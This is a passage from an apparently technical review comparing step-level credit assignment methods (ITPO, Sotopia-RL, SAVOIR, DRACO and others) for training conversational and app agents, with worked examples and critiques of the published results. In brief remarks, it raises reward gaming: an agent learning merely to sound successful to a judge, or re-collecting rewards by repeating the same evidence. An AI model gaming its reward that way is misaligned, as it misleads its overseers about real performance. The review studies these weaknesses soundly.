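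In each iteration, the trainer collects conversations, updates the scoring model on their outcome scores, and uses the updated model to rate their turns. The plain version of ITPO then combines an advantage based on the turn rewards with one based on the outcome, in equal proportions. Wang and colleagues found that this version needed the outcome advantage to converge, so the implicit rewards weren't enough to train an agent on their own.

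The normalised version, Norm-ITPO, uses the turn rewards only to decide how to share out the outcome score:

$$\tilde r_k = y\cdot\frac{\exp(r_k/\eta)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(r_i/\eta)}$$

The fraction is a softmax, which converts any list of $K$ numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The temperature $\eta$ controls how unequal the shares are.

Suppose an agent plays a doctor in a three-turn consultation. It asks a useful question, then asks something the patient has already answered, and then gives a diagnosis with advice. If the second turn had just four tokens, with scaled log ratios of −0.1, 0.05, −0.2 and 0.05, its reward would be −0.2. Let the rewards for the other turns be 0.6 and 0.2. The total is 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.65. If the judge gives the consultation 8 out of 10, the target is 0.8, so cross-entropy pushes the total up towards 1.39. Before that update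 takes effect, the normalised version would divide the 0.8 as follows:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 0.600 | −0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Share of the outcome, $\eta = 0.05$ | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.800 |
| Share of the outcome, $\eta = 0.4$ | 0.532 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.800 |
| Share of the outcome, $\eta = 10$ | 0.277 | 0.256 | 0.267 | 0.800 |

The best-rated turn gets all the credit as the temperature approaches zero, and every turn gets an equal share (0.267 here) as the temperature grows without limit. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.4 for all their tasks.

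They normalise the implicit rewards because their scale drifts during training. On a fixed set of conversations, higher total rewards went with better outcomes throughout training, but the difference in total reward that corresponded to a given difference in outcome kept changing. This is a particular problem for a critic, because the scale of the values it has to predict keeps changing. Consistent with this, normalising helped more with PPO than with RLOO on the medical task.

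Normalising also loses information. The repeated question had a negative reward but gets a positive share, so the agent learns to avoid it only if the second turns of other conversations in the group got more. If a conversation scores zero, every turn gets zero, however good some of them were. This matters on hard tasks, where most conversations fail. Turns in long conversations also get less, because more of them share the same score.

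Wang and colleagues interpret each share as the probability that its turn was decisive. Their derivation assumes that exactly one turn was decisive, which poorly describes a negotiation where an early question makes a later argument possible.

### Three tasks with something to compare against

ITPO's experiments used conversations of at most five or six turns. The agent was Qwen2.5-3B, and a larger model of the same family, Qwen2.5-14B, both played the user and served as the judge. Unlike in the iStar experiments, there is no doubt about the judge, which was the same in training and evaluation. In each task, the score depends partly on material that the agent doesn't see:

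| Task | Simulated user | What the score rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring, 500 problems | A student who has the full problem but reveals it bit by bit | A known answer, which the judge compares with the agent's |
| Document writing, 500 articles | A user who wants a particular article and knows its summary | A reference text, through the overlap in wording |
| Medical recommendation, 550 cases | A patient with a written profile | A known diagnosis, then the judge's opinion of how well the advice matches reference advice |

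None of these scores is an opinion in the way SOTOPIA's are. In maths tutoring, the judge only has to check whether two answers agree. In document writing, the model extracts the final draft from the conversation, and a formula called BLEU scores it by counting the word sequences that the draft shares with the reference article.

The medical task gives the judge the most discretion. A wrong diagnosis scores 0. A correct diagnosis scores 8 to 10 if the advice matches the reference and adds nothing unnecessary, and 1 or 2 if the advice is vague or padded. The instructions forbid scores from 3 to 7. A doctor who makes the right diagnosis and gives the right treatment, but pads it with tips about diet and sleep, can therefore score 2 instead of 8.

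### What ITPO achieved

Wang and colleagues compared both versions of ITPO with four other ways to assign credit under RLOO and GRPO. One gave the whole outcome to every turn. Another split it among the turns at random. A third had the 14-billion-parameter model read the conversation, together with the correct answer or reference text, and choose each turn's share. The last was PRIME, with its token rewards. The figures are accuracy for maths, BLEU for writing and the judge's score for medicine, all out of 100:

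| Method | Maths: RLOO | Maths: GRPO | Writing: RLOO | Writing: GRPO | Medical: RLOO | Medical: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 29.1 | 26.4 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 65.1 | 66.4 |
| Random split | 30.0 | 26.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 63.2 | 62.0 |
| Split by a model | 28.9 | 30.6 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 66.8 | 63.1 |
| PRIME | 29.8 | 30.2 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 61.4 | 56.4 |
| ITPO, plain | 29.1 | 26.4 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
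| ITPO, normalised | 32.5 | 31.1 | 44.8 | 42.8 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

Before training, the agent scored 25.8, 25.0 and 25.5 on the three tasks.

The normalised version has the best result in five of the six columns and beats the random split by 2.5 to 9.8 points. Like the normalised version, the random split gives only positive shares and spreads the score more thinly in long conversations, so the advantage probably comes from what the scoring model learned about the turns. An equal split would have been a better control because random shares add noise to the updates.

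The plain version's results are less convincing. In maths tutoring, it matched the accuracy of outcome-only training to two decimal places and was less accurate than PRIME and the random split. It did clearly better on the other two tasks. With PPO and a critic, the normalised version again beat outcome-only training on every task, though by only 0.3 points in maths.

PRIME's scoring model ranked the conversations within a group about as well as ITPO's did, based on each conversation's total score. The Kendall correlation between total score and outcome was between 0.5 and 0.75 in all cases. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.5 means that three out of four pairs are in the right order. PRIME's weaker results on the writing and medical tasks are therefore unlikely to come from ranking whole conversations less accurately. A more plausible cause is the way each method assigns credit to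 the parts of a conversation.

Wang and colleagues base their headline percentages on a different measure, which subtracts a penalty for the length of the agent's output. By this measure, normalised ITPO scored 29.3 in maths tutoring, 34.4% higher than outcome-only RLOO's 21.8. Accuracy rose by only 3.4 points. More than half of the reported gain came from shorter output (about 620 tokens instead of 1,440), which students may well prefer but which is not an improvement in accuracy. The penalty implied by the results is also about five points per thousand tokens, ten times the rate the paper specifies.

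Nearly all the maths accuracies are rounded multiples of 1/1600. Since each test problem got 32 attempts, this suggests a test set of 50 problems, so a lead of 3.4 points would be fewer than two problems. The results don't include the spread across training runs, so it is hard to tell how much they would change in a new run. The differences in writing are more convincing because they are larger and because the normalised version also beat outcome-only training on writing with two other agents, of 4 and 7 billion parameters.

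### Would people notice the difference?

In most of these comparisons, implicit step rewards increased the score the agent was trained to raise. No people took part in the conversations or scored the results, so the experiments don't directly measure how much better the agents would seem to a human user.

In maths tutoring, the score is closely related to what people care about, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who checks it. The main uncertainty is how closely the simulated user resembles a real student. Wang and colleagues told it to be vague at first, minimise its effort and occasionally make mistakes, which is a reasonable but simplified version of how students behave. They also set its temperature to zero for evaluation, so it should nearly always give the same reply to the same conversation, while human students are less predictable.

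A higher BLEU score is harder to interpret because BLEU measures overlap with the wording of one article, and an equally good article in different words would score badly. BLEU also penalises drafts that are shorter than the reference. Agents trained with RLOO or GRPO on outcomes alone wrote about 400 tokens per conversation, compared with about 1,000 for ITPO, so some of ITPO's lead may come from drafts of a more suitable length. In medicine, a more accurate diagnosis would matter to patients, but the score combines diagnostic accuracy with the strict rule about superfluous advice.

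SOTOPIA gives the least reason for confidence because there is no answer key to check its scores against. A half-point gain in the score GPT-4o assigns could mean that the agent negotiates better, or that it has learned to sound as though it achieved its goal. People could compare conversations by the GRPO and iStar agents in the same scenarios without knowing which agent produced each, but Liu and colleagues report no such comparison.

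## Training experiments in which a judge assigns credit to steps directly

If a model can score a whole conversation, the trainer can also ask it which turns mattered. This is simpler than deriving step rewards from preferences and can provide much more information. A judge that has read the salary negotiation can point to the admission in turn 3, while a preference only indicates that another conversation went better. But the trainer then relies on the judge to divide the credit as well as to set the total. Some researchers reduce this reliance by simulating how the conversation would have gone without certain turns.

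### Sotopia-RL: rating the turns of a finished conversation

The method of Yu and colleagues, Sotopia-RL, starts from conversations in which GPT-4o played both characters in 100 SOTOPIA scenarios. GPT-4o then reads each finished conversation and rates how much each of one character's utterances mattered to the result. A rating of 0 means no impact, 1 or 2 a moderate impact and 3 a significant one. The trainer converts the rating into a share $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the conversation's score $G$:

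$$r_t = G\cdot\alpha_t$$

Suppose GPT-4o rated the six turns of the salary negotiation 0, 2, 0, 3, 2 and 1, and each turn's share is its rating divided by 3. If the negotiation's score is 7, multiplying it by the shares gives rewards of 0, 4.7, 0, 7, 4.7 and 2.3. The shares don't have to add up to 1, so several turns can each get most of the score. Rewards can't be negative, so the admission in turn 3 gets the same reward as the polite thanks in turn 1.

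GPT-4o also rates each utterance for its effect on the relationship and for how much new knowledge the agent gained from it. Yu and colleagues argue that some utterances help indirectly, by building rapport or keeping the conversation going. They rescale the rewards on each dimension from 0 to 1, then average the three. Their formula doesn't specify whether they rescale within each conversation or across all of them. If they rescale within each conversation, the score $G$ has no effect, because multiplying every reward by 7 or by 4 doesn't change where each one lies between the lowest and the highest.

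These ratings depend on hindsight, which isn't available for a new reply in the middle of a conversation. Yu and colleagues therefore train a reward model to predict an utterance's reward from the utterance and the conversation before it. The model minimises squared error, so its best prediction is an average. If the recruiter accepts a bold request half the time, the model should learn the average of the rewards that the request earned when it was accepted and when it was refused. Correct step rewards require this average over the partner's possible responses, and training on preferences fails to produce it. The model needs enough similar conversations to estimate the average.

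The agent first learns to imitate GPT-4o's conversations (behaviour cloning). Then, from a given point in a conversation, it writes 16 alternative replies, the reward model scores them, and GRPO standardises the scores within the 16. Training does not require continuing the conversation after any of these replies. Because all 16 follow the same history, the method can compare actions taken from the same state, even though conversations almost never return to an earlier state. The comparison also makes negative rewards unnecessary, because an admission with a reward of 0 becomes less likely as long as the other replies at that point score higher.

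### What Sotopia-RL achieved

With GPT-4o as partner and judge, the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 7.17 for goal completion on the hard scenarios and 8.31 on the full set. GPT-4o scored 6.97 and 8.19 when it took the trained model's place. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent did more than imitate its teacher.

They also tested other ways of dividing the score. In these tests, the partner was the agent as it stood after behaviour cloning:

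| Division of the score | Dimensions rated | Goal score, hard scenarios | Goal score, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour cloning only) | none | 6.76 | 7.80 |
| Same reward for every utterance | goal | 5.61 | 6.76 |
| Whole reward to one utterance | goal | 6.64 | 7.72 |
| Shares that add up to 1 | goal | 6.74 | 7.97 |
| Free shares | goal | 7.21 | 8.11 |
| Free shares | relationship | 7.24 | 8.33 |
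| Free shares | knowledge | 6.93 | 7.76 |
| Free shares (Sotopia-RL) | all three | 7.81 | 8.57 |

Giving every utterance the same reward made the agent worse than behaviour cloning alone, but this baseline differs from ordinary GRPO on whole conversations. Its reward model had to predict a conversation's final score from a single reply. The predicted scores for 16 replies to the same history probably differ little, so the standardised scores may have been mostly noise. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO on whole conversations improved the same base model considerably.

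An agent trained only on relationship ratings did as well at reaching its goals as one trained on goal ratings, so the gain can't depend entirely on finding the utterances that advanced the goal. Friendliness may help agents reach their goals in these scenarios, or GPT-4o may just give friendly conversations higher goal scores.

The effects of reweighting the dimensions are hard to explain. Doubling the weight of one dimension lowered the goal score on the hard scenarios from 7.81 to between 7.05 and 7.41, with the lowest score coming from doubling the weight of the goal ratings. Adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered it to 6.30. Such small changes are unlikely to matter this much, so some of the difference probably comes from variation between training runs. If so, the gain from adding relationship and knowledge ratings (from 7.21 to 7.81) is uncertain too. Repeated testing also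 adds some variation, since Yu and colleagues report both 7.17 and 7.39 for Sotopia-RL on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner.

Giving the judge the whole conversation seems to have helped a great deal. When GPT-4o rated each utterance using only the conversation before it, the trained agent scored 6.69, no better than after behaviour cloning. The agent scored 7.81 when GPT-4o rated utterances using the whole conversation.

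Yu and colleagues also used their reward models to pick the best of several replies from the behaviour-cloning model, without training the agent further. The reward model trained on all three dimensions reached only 6.85, while the one trained on shares that add up to 1 reached 7.20. The reward models ranked quite differently when used to pick replies than when used for training, which makes it harder to attribute Sotopia-RL's success to more accurate credit.

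### SAVOIR: measuring credit by simulation

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, object that ratings like these have no theoretical basis and reflect only what happened, not what an utterance made possible. (This group did not develop GiGPO.) *SAVOIR* uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are the agent's $n$ utterances, which form the set $N$.

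For any subset $S$ of the utterances, the trainer builds a shortened conversation that contains only those utterances and the partner's replies to them. Models playing both sides continue it to the end twice, a judge scores the results, and the average is the subset's value $v(S)$. The score gives goal completion a weight of 0.5, relationship 0.3 and knowledge 0.2. The Shapley value of utterance $i$ is

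$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

In words, add the utterances one at a time, note how much the value rises when utterance $i$ joins, and average over all possible orders. Suppose there are two utterances. The value is 4 with neither, 5 with only the first, 4 with only the second and 8 with both:

| Order of joining | First utterance adds | Second utterance adds |
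|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 5 − 4 = 1 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Second, then first | 8 − 4 = 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The second utterance adds nothing on its own but adds 3 points after the first, much as the request for $98,000 may have worked only because of the earlier question about how the company set its offer. The first utterance gets the 1 point it adds alone, and each utterance gets half of the 3 points that required both. The credits add up to 4, the whole gain from 4 to 8.

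The next step removes that last property, because the trainer rescales the values within each conversation to run from 0 to 10. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a character's four utterances have Shapley values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which become 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The last utterance improved the expected result but gets 0. The best utterance in any conversation gets 10, however badly the conversation went. In the two-utterance example, the credits of 2.5 and 1.5 become 10 and 0, so the two utterances no longer share the credit as the Shapley value was supposed to ensure.

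### Conversations with utterances deleted

Some of the shortened conversations are hard to interpret. Suppose the trainer deletes turn 4 of the salary negotiation, in which the agent asked for $98,000, together with the recruiter's refusal. If turn 5 stays, the agent now offers a signing bonus as an alternative to a request that is missing from the transcript. The simulated recruiter has to continue from a conversation that would rarely occur, and a low score might reflect the confusing transcript rather than the loss of a good argument.

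Another problem with deletion is that Shapley values compare the agent's request at turn 4 with saying nothing. The agent has to say something at that turn, so training needs a measure of how much better the request was than the agent's other possible replies.

On the other hand, the simulated continuation lets the agent make up for a removed turn. If turn 4 is removed, the agent can still ask for $98,000 later, so the original request gets little credit. This may be fair if the agent would have made the request anyway. A damaging admission is different because the agent can't take it back. Removing it should raise the expected score, which gives it a negative Shapley value, at least before the rescaling.

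### SAVOIR's cost and results

Sixteen utterances have 65,536 subsets, so the trainer samples some of them and estimates the Shapley values with a weighted regression (KernelSHAP). The published formula gives 194 subsets for 16 utterances, although Feng and colleagues give 98. With two continuations per subset, each real conversation requires either 388 or 196 simulated ones. They say this stage took 20 hours on two GPUs. The total number of simulations is hard to check because they describe their 7,500 annotations both as conversations and as single utterances. If they mean conversations, even the lower figure implies about 1.5 million simulated continuations, and a judge has to score each of them.

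SAVOIR uses the same base model as Sotopia-RL and conversations that Yu and colleagues had published. The goal scores below come from the two papers. The weaker partner is the behaviour-cloning model in Yu and colleagues' experiments and, according to Feng and colleagues, a copy of the agent in theirs:

| Partner | Scenarios | Sotopia-RL, original paper | Sotopia-RL, SAVOIR paper | SAVOIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
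| GPT-4o | hard | 7.17 | 6.68 | 7.18 |
| GPT-4o | all | 8.31 | 8.31 | 8.42 |
| Weaker partner | hard | 7.81 | 7.81 | 7.93 |
| Weaker partner | all | 8.57 | 7.80 | 8.43 |

Feng and colleagues say they reproduced the Sotopia-RL results with the official code, under the same computing limits as their own method. But only the 6.68 is new. The 8.31 and 7.81 match the original paper, and the 7.80 matches that paper's result for behaviour cloning, not for Sotopia-RL. With the original figures, SAVOIR's lead on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o falls from 0.50 to 0.01, and on the full set with the weaker partner it trails by 0.14 instead of leading.

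The lower figure of 6.68 may still be a fair result for a run with less computing power. Yu and colleagues trained with GRPO on eight GPUs for 24 hours, while Feng and colleagues used two GPUs for 56 hours. Neither paper reports how much results vary between training runs, so we cannot tell which comparison is more representative.

SAVOIR's advantage over Sotopia-RL also shrinks with another partner. Against Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the hard scenarios, SAVOIR scored 6.64 and Sotopia-RL 6.54. The amount of data mattered more. With 2,000 annotated conversations instead of 7,500, SAVOIR scored 6.23 with GPT-4o as partner, well below the Sotopia-RL baseline.

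Feng and colleagues tried the two parts of their method separately. Using the value of each utterance on its own, without Shapley values, gave 6.89. Using Shapley values without simulated continuations gave 6.96. They say this second version used the final result of the complete conversation as the value of every subset, which would give every utterance the same credit. The description must therefore be incomplete, and it is unclear what this version measured.

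### DRACO: moving credit towards the steps that a judge cites

Gandhi and colleagues tested DRACO in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. The agent writes code to carry out tasks such as accepting all pending payment requests from friends and coworkers. Unit tests measure its success, but training uses only the assessments of a judge model, GPT-5.4.

For each task, the agent makes six attempts, and training proceeds as follows:

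1. The judge writes criteria for the task, adds more after reading each attempt, and merges them into one list. For the payment task, the criteria included whether the agent had approved all the eligible requests and no others.
2. The judge marks each attempt as passing or failing each criterion, or as outside its scope. The trainer drops criteria that no attempt failed.
3. An attempt's reward is the number of passes minus the number of fails, divided by their sum. GRPO turns the six rewards into advantages.
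4. For every verdict, the judge cites the steps responsible. The quality $Q_j$ of step $j$ is the share of passes among the verdicts that cite it. A step without citations gets the average quality of the cited steps.
5. The trainer redistributes the attempt's advantage $A$ among its steps.

The redistribution uses weights $w_j$. In an attempt with a positive advantage, $w_j = Q_j$, so good steps get most of the credit. If the advantage is negative, $w_j = 1 - Q_j$, so bad steps get most of the blame. For a step with $n_j$ tokens in an attempt with $N$ tokens, the step's advantage is

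$$a_j = A\cdot\frac{N\,w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k}$$

For example, an attempt might have three steps of equal length with qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. If the attempt's advantage is 1, the weights add up to 1.5 and the steps get advantages of 2, 1 and 0. GRPO would give each step 1, for the same total of 3. If the attempt's advantage is −1, the steps get 0, −1 and −2.

Under DRACO, a step's advantage never has the opposite sign to its attempt's, whereas iStar allows this. The negotiation that scored 8 had an advantage of +1.41. The lowest advantage DRACO could give the admission in that conversation is 0. Training would then stop encouraging the admission there, but would discourage it only in below-average conversations. Under iStar, a step advantage of −2 would bring the admission's total to −0.59, so training would discourage it even in this above-average conversation. DRACO's rule prevents this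 correction but gives some protection against the judge's mistakes, since a wrong citation can never make the agent avoid a good step in an above-average attempt.

Each step's quality is based on little evidence. At least half of the cited steps have only one citation, so a single verdict often determines whether a step's quality is 0 or 1.

### DRACO's results on AppWorld

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks and tested it on 168 standard tasks and 417 challenge tasks, which involve unfamiliar apps. Tasks come in groups called scenarios, and an agent completes a scenario only by completing every task in it. The figures are percentages, averaged over the last three checkpoints of each run:

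| Training | Standard tasks | Standard scenarios | Challenge tasks | Challenge scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 41.1 | 49.7 | 30.2 |
| On the checker, with GRPO | 80.0 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 38.3 |
| Fixed criteria, no step credit | 81.1 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 42.4 |
| Fixed criteria, step credit | 81.9 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 39.2 |
| New criteria, no step credit | 82.1 | 64.9 | 59.3 | 40.6 |
| New criteria, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 40.7 |

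The "fixed criteria" are a single list of 21 criteria that the judge wrote for all tasks before training. Step credit with new criteria for each task raised success by 3.2 points on the standard tasks and by 5.7 points on their scenarios. It also reduced the average number of steps per standard task from 16.4 to 14.7.

The benefit on the challenge set is much less clear. Step credit added 2.2 points on tasks but only 0.1 on scenarios. With fixed criteria, step credit lowered both scores. The version with fixed criteria and no step credit also completed more scenarios than full DRACO. Each result comes from one training run. The spreads Gandhi and colleagues report cover checkpoints within a run, so they don't show whether a new run would reproduce a difference of two or three points.

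Gandhi and colleagues attribute the weak results for fixed criteria to step credit often being unable to distinguish between steps. When all the verdicts on an attempt agree, every step has the same quality. This happened in 76.4% of attempts with fixed criteria, because the agent soon learned to satisfy nearly all of them, and in 48.1% with new criteria.

But the formula still changes the update in many of these attempts. Suppose an attempt has an advantage of 1 and two equally good steps, one of 100 tokens and one of 300. GRPO gives every token an advantage of 1. DRACO gives each step the same total advantage, so tokens in the short step get 2 and tokens in the long step get 0.67. The version without step credit lacks both the citations and this adjustment for length, so some of DRACO's gain could come from giving short steps more influence. A version with the adjustment but equal qualities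 for all steps would have separated the two effects.

Training on a judge's opinions beat training on the checker, even though the checker is more reliable. The checker gives only a yes or no for the whole task, and GRPO gets no training signal when all six attempts receive the same answer. GPT-5.4 gave several verdicts on each attempt and chose criteria on which attempts differed. The comparison therefore shows the value of more detailed feedback from a strong model, not that the judge was more accurate than the tests. Even random rewards raised success on the standard tasks from 69.4% to 74.0%, so part of every gain in the table may have little to do with the content of the reward.

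When Gandhi and colleagues trained the older Qwen2.5-32B with DRACO, the model's success rate on the standard tasks rose from 35.7% to 62.9%. They quote 66.2% for SALT, a method that assigns step credit from the checker's results. A good checker may therefore still be better when the training method makes full use of it.

### Methods that add judged steps to a known outcome

ProCAP, TRCA and HCAPO also assign credit to individual steps, but they use a separate outcome reward. In most of their tests, a checker provides most or all of that reward.

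*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's outcome advantage and adds credit from a judge. The judge labels every step on whether it complied with the task's requirements, whether it used earlier information properly, and whether it made progress. Fixed rules turn the labels into a number. For example, progress adds 0.5 and misuse of information subtracts 0.6. One agent, which had to remove a song from every playlist, deleted it from one but overlooked another playlist it had already seen, so the step got 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. A step that violates a core requirement gets −0.9 regardless of how much progress it makes.

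On AppWorld, ProCAP raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter model from 61.7% with GRPO to 73.5%. TRIAGE, which has a judge give each step a single role such as "decisive" or "exploration", reached 70.6%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the differences were smaller (49.4% for GRPO, 51.5% for ProCAP and 48.2% for TRIAGE).

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether their judge needs hindsight, but their results were less consistent than those of Yu and colleagues. When the judge could read the agent's reasoning, showing it five later steps lowered the success rate from 51.5% to 49.7%. When the reasoning was hidden, showing the later steps raised the success rate from 51.3% to 54.5%. Even without later steps, ProCAP's judge sees the environment's immediate response, such as an error message. In Sotopia-RL's test without hindsight, the judge saw only what came before the utterance, not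 the partner's reply, which may explain why that judge did so much worse.

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of successes early in training. Of the attempts it sampled from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% failed, but human annotators and a model judge found useful signs, such as validity or measurable progress, in 72.2% of the actions in those failed attempts. Before training, TRCA therefore has a language model write criteria for each type of task, covering finding relevant evidence, completing required operations and making invalid moves. During training, it checks each step against these criteria without calling a judge model.

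An agent could collect such rewards repeatedly by finding the same evidence again. To counter this, TRCA adds a reward for steps that meet a condition for the first time, though its other reward for meeting conditions can still repeat. Zhang and colleagues report that, with a 7-billion-parameter model, TRCA scored 6.0% to 12.6% higher than competing methods on WebShop. The approach suits environments where the response to an action shows whether it met a condition, such as finding an object. It would be harder to check this way whether a remark had won the recruiter's trust.

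HCAPO uses hindsight instead of fixed criteria. After an attempt ends, a language model revises the estimated value of its earlier steps. Gandhi and colleagues classify HCAPO as needing a true outcome signal. Zhang and colleagues report that, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, HCAPO had the highest success rate of any method on ALFWorld's cleaning tasks, at 97.6%, compared with 92.5% for TRCA. Hindsight is more useful when the outcome is known, because the model can explain a failure without first having to decide whether one occurred.

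### Cost, data and assumptions compared with implicit rewards

The methods differ in what they ask of a judge and in where they spend additional computation:

| Method | What the judge or language model supplies | Main additional work | Uses a separate outcome reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iStar | One score per trajectory | Training a scoring model alongside the agent | No |
| Sotopia-RL | Ratings of every utterance | Rating a fixed set of conversations and training a reward model | No |
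| SAVOIR | A score for each simulated continuation | Hundreds of continuations per conversation | No |
| DRACO | Criteria, verdicts and cited steps | About 20 judge calls per six attempts | No |
| ProCAP | Three labels per step | Judging every step during training | Yes |
| TRCA | Criteria for each type of task | Checking every step against the criteria | Yes |

DRACO's judge calls cost $1,607 for 100 training iterations, or about 17 cents per attempt. The agent can judge its own attempts for about a fifth of the price, but it makes errors, which a later section examines. iStar needs only one judgment per conversation, but its SOTOPIA runs of 800 iterations still required about 100,000 judgments. Sotopia-RL calls the judge only before reinforcement learning begins, but its reward model, unlike iStar's, then stays fixed. It may become less accurate as the agent's conversations become less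 like the GPT-4o conversations the reward model was trained on.

Direct ratings work only if the judge can recognise which steps mattered. Implicit rewards don't require that ability, but they do require enough comparisons to separate the steps' contributions, and the partner's unpredictable replies must not distort the preferences too much.

The published SOTOPIA scores are not enough to tell which approach works better. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent and GPT-4o as the partner, iStar scored 6.76 on the hard scenarios, about 0.4 points below Sotopia-RL and SAVOIR. On the full set, all three scored within 0.11 points of each other. But Sotopia-RL and SAVOIR, unlike iStar, began by training the agent to imitate GPT-4o. The papers also report different scores for the untrained model on the hard scenarios, 5.51 in Liu and colleagues' tests and 5.90 in Feng and colleagues' tests.

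The ITPO experiments come closest to a direct comparison. Normalised implicit rewards beat shares of credit chosen by a larger model in all six comparisons. But that model had to split a fixed total among the turns, and Yu and colleagues found that such shares worked much less well than scores that did not have to add up to a fixed total. ITPO may therefore have beaten a weak version of direct rating.

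## Measurements of whether individual step rewards are right

An agent can improve even when the wrong steps get the credit. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised success on AppWorld's standard tasks by almost five points. So to check whether step scores are right, researchers have to compare them with something other than the agent's later performance. Most studies that do this use the opinions of people or other models. Much of the remaining evidence is about scores for whole responses or whole trajectories, and bears on single steps only indirectly.

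### How quickly turn scores settle

Wang and colleagues tracked ITPO's implicit rewards on a fixed set of 400 conversations, eight for each of 50 tasks. They re-rated these conversations with the scoring model at intervals during training, then calculated the rank correlation between each set of ratings and the average ratings from the last 70 training steps. In maths tutoring, the ranking of turns approached its final form early in training, while the ranking of tokens took much longer. The plain and normalised versions of ITPO also ended up ranking turns similarly.

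Wang and colleagues conclude that both scoring models learn the same underlying signal despite random differences in training. But the models start as copies of the same language model and are trained on the same kind of outcome scores with the same loss, so they could easily share mistakes.

Stable scores can still be wrong, because the test compares them with the model's own later ratings. A scoring model that learned within 20 updates to favour the longest turn, and then never changed, would pass perfectly. The test better supports the narrower claim that turn rewards are less erratic than token rewards.

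### Human opinions about the best and worst turns

For a more demanding test, Wang and colleagues drew 32 conversations at random from the same set. Three human experts picked the best and worst turn in each one, judging by the quality of the response, and resolved their disagreements to reach a consensus. This gave 64 choices to compare with the models' choices:

| Source of the choices | Matches with the experts, out of 64 | Share |
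|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16 | 25% |
| ITPO, plain | 47 | 73% |
| ITPO, normalised | 48 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, with extended reasoning | 58 | 91% |

If the 64 choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the normalised version would be about 63% to 84%. Two choices from the same conversation aren't fully independent, but the result is still far above chance. This is the most direct evidence that implicit rewards can identify important turns in a conversation.

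Random choice is a weak baseline, though. In maths tutoring, the simulated student withholds part of the problem, so an early clarifying question is nearly always a good turn. A rule that always picked the first turn as the best might therefore match the experts quite often while ignoring what was said. Comparing ITPO with that rule, or with one that picked turns by length, would show how much more ITPO had learned.

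The test also covers only the extremes. When ITPO misses the best turn, the match count is the same whether it ranked that turn second or last. But training uses the rewards of all the turns and the sizes of the differences between them.

The experts judged the quality of each turn, which can differ from its contribution to the result. An eloquent argument may be the best turn in a negotiation but contribute nothing because the recruiter ignores it, and a clumsy question may uncover the information that decides the outcome.

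Gemini matched the experts better than ITPO did, but in training, normalised ITPO beat credit assigned directly by a 14-billion-parameter judge. That judge may have been much worse than Gemini at picking out turns, or agreement with experts may matter less for training than one would expect. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

This evidence also comes from a scoring model trained on outcome scores, so it may not apply to iStar, which learns from a judge's preferences in SOTOPIA.

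### Agreement between models that assign credit

In Sotopia-RL, a language model rates how much each utterance contributed to a finished conversation. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with other models, the models' ratings agreed closely, with Spearman correlations above 0.7. They conclude that a good prompt can produce precise credit without the strongest available model.

Agreement among the models is limited evidence of accuracy because they may make the same mistakes. They read the same transcript with the same instructions and learned from similar text. If they all overrate warm, long or explicit utterances, they will agree on scores that are too high. They also all know how the conversation ended, so they may all credit a harmless remark that happened to precede a success.

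Suppose each model's rating is the sum of the utterance's true contribution, an error that all the models share and an error of its own, and that these three parts vary independently. If a quarter of the variance comes from the models' own errors, the correlation between any two models is 0.75. How well the ratings track the truth depends on the other three quarters:

| Variance from true contribution | Variance from shared error | Correlation between models | Correlation with the truth |
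|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 30% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0% | 75% | 0.75 | 0 |

Agreement of this strength therefore rules out ratings that are mostly random, but not ratings that are consistently wrong.

Yu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of four people, who rated every utterance in 20 conversations. GPT-4o's Pearson correlations with the four were 0.64, 0.66, 0.76 and 0.77. Their average, 0.71, was fairly close to the 0.82 average among the people themselves, whose correlations with one another ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. This is better evidence than agreement among models, because people are less likely to share a language model's particular biases. However, people can share the model's hindsight, and Yu and colleagues had refined the prompt using earlier human annotations.

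The agent learns from a reward model's predictions of these ratings, and a human check of the ratings doesn't show how accurate the predictions are.

Yu and colleagues argue that the ratings don't need to match human judgment directly as long as models and people judge that the trained agent does better. That is sensible if the only goal is a better agent, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the step scores to explain why a conversation failed or to predict which habits further training will reinforce.

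### People's preferences between two reward models

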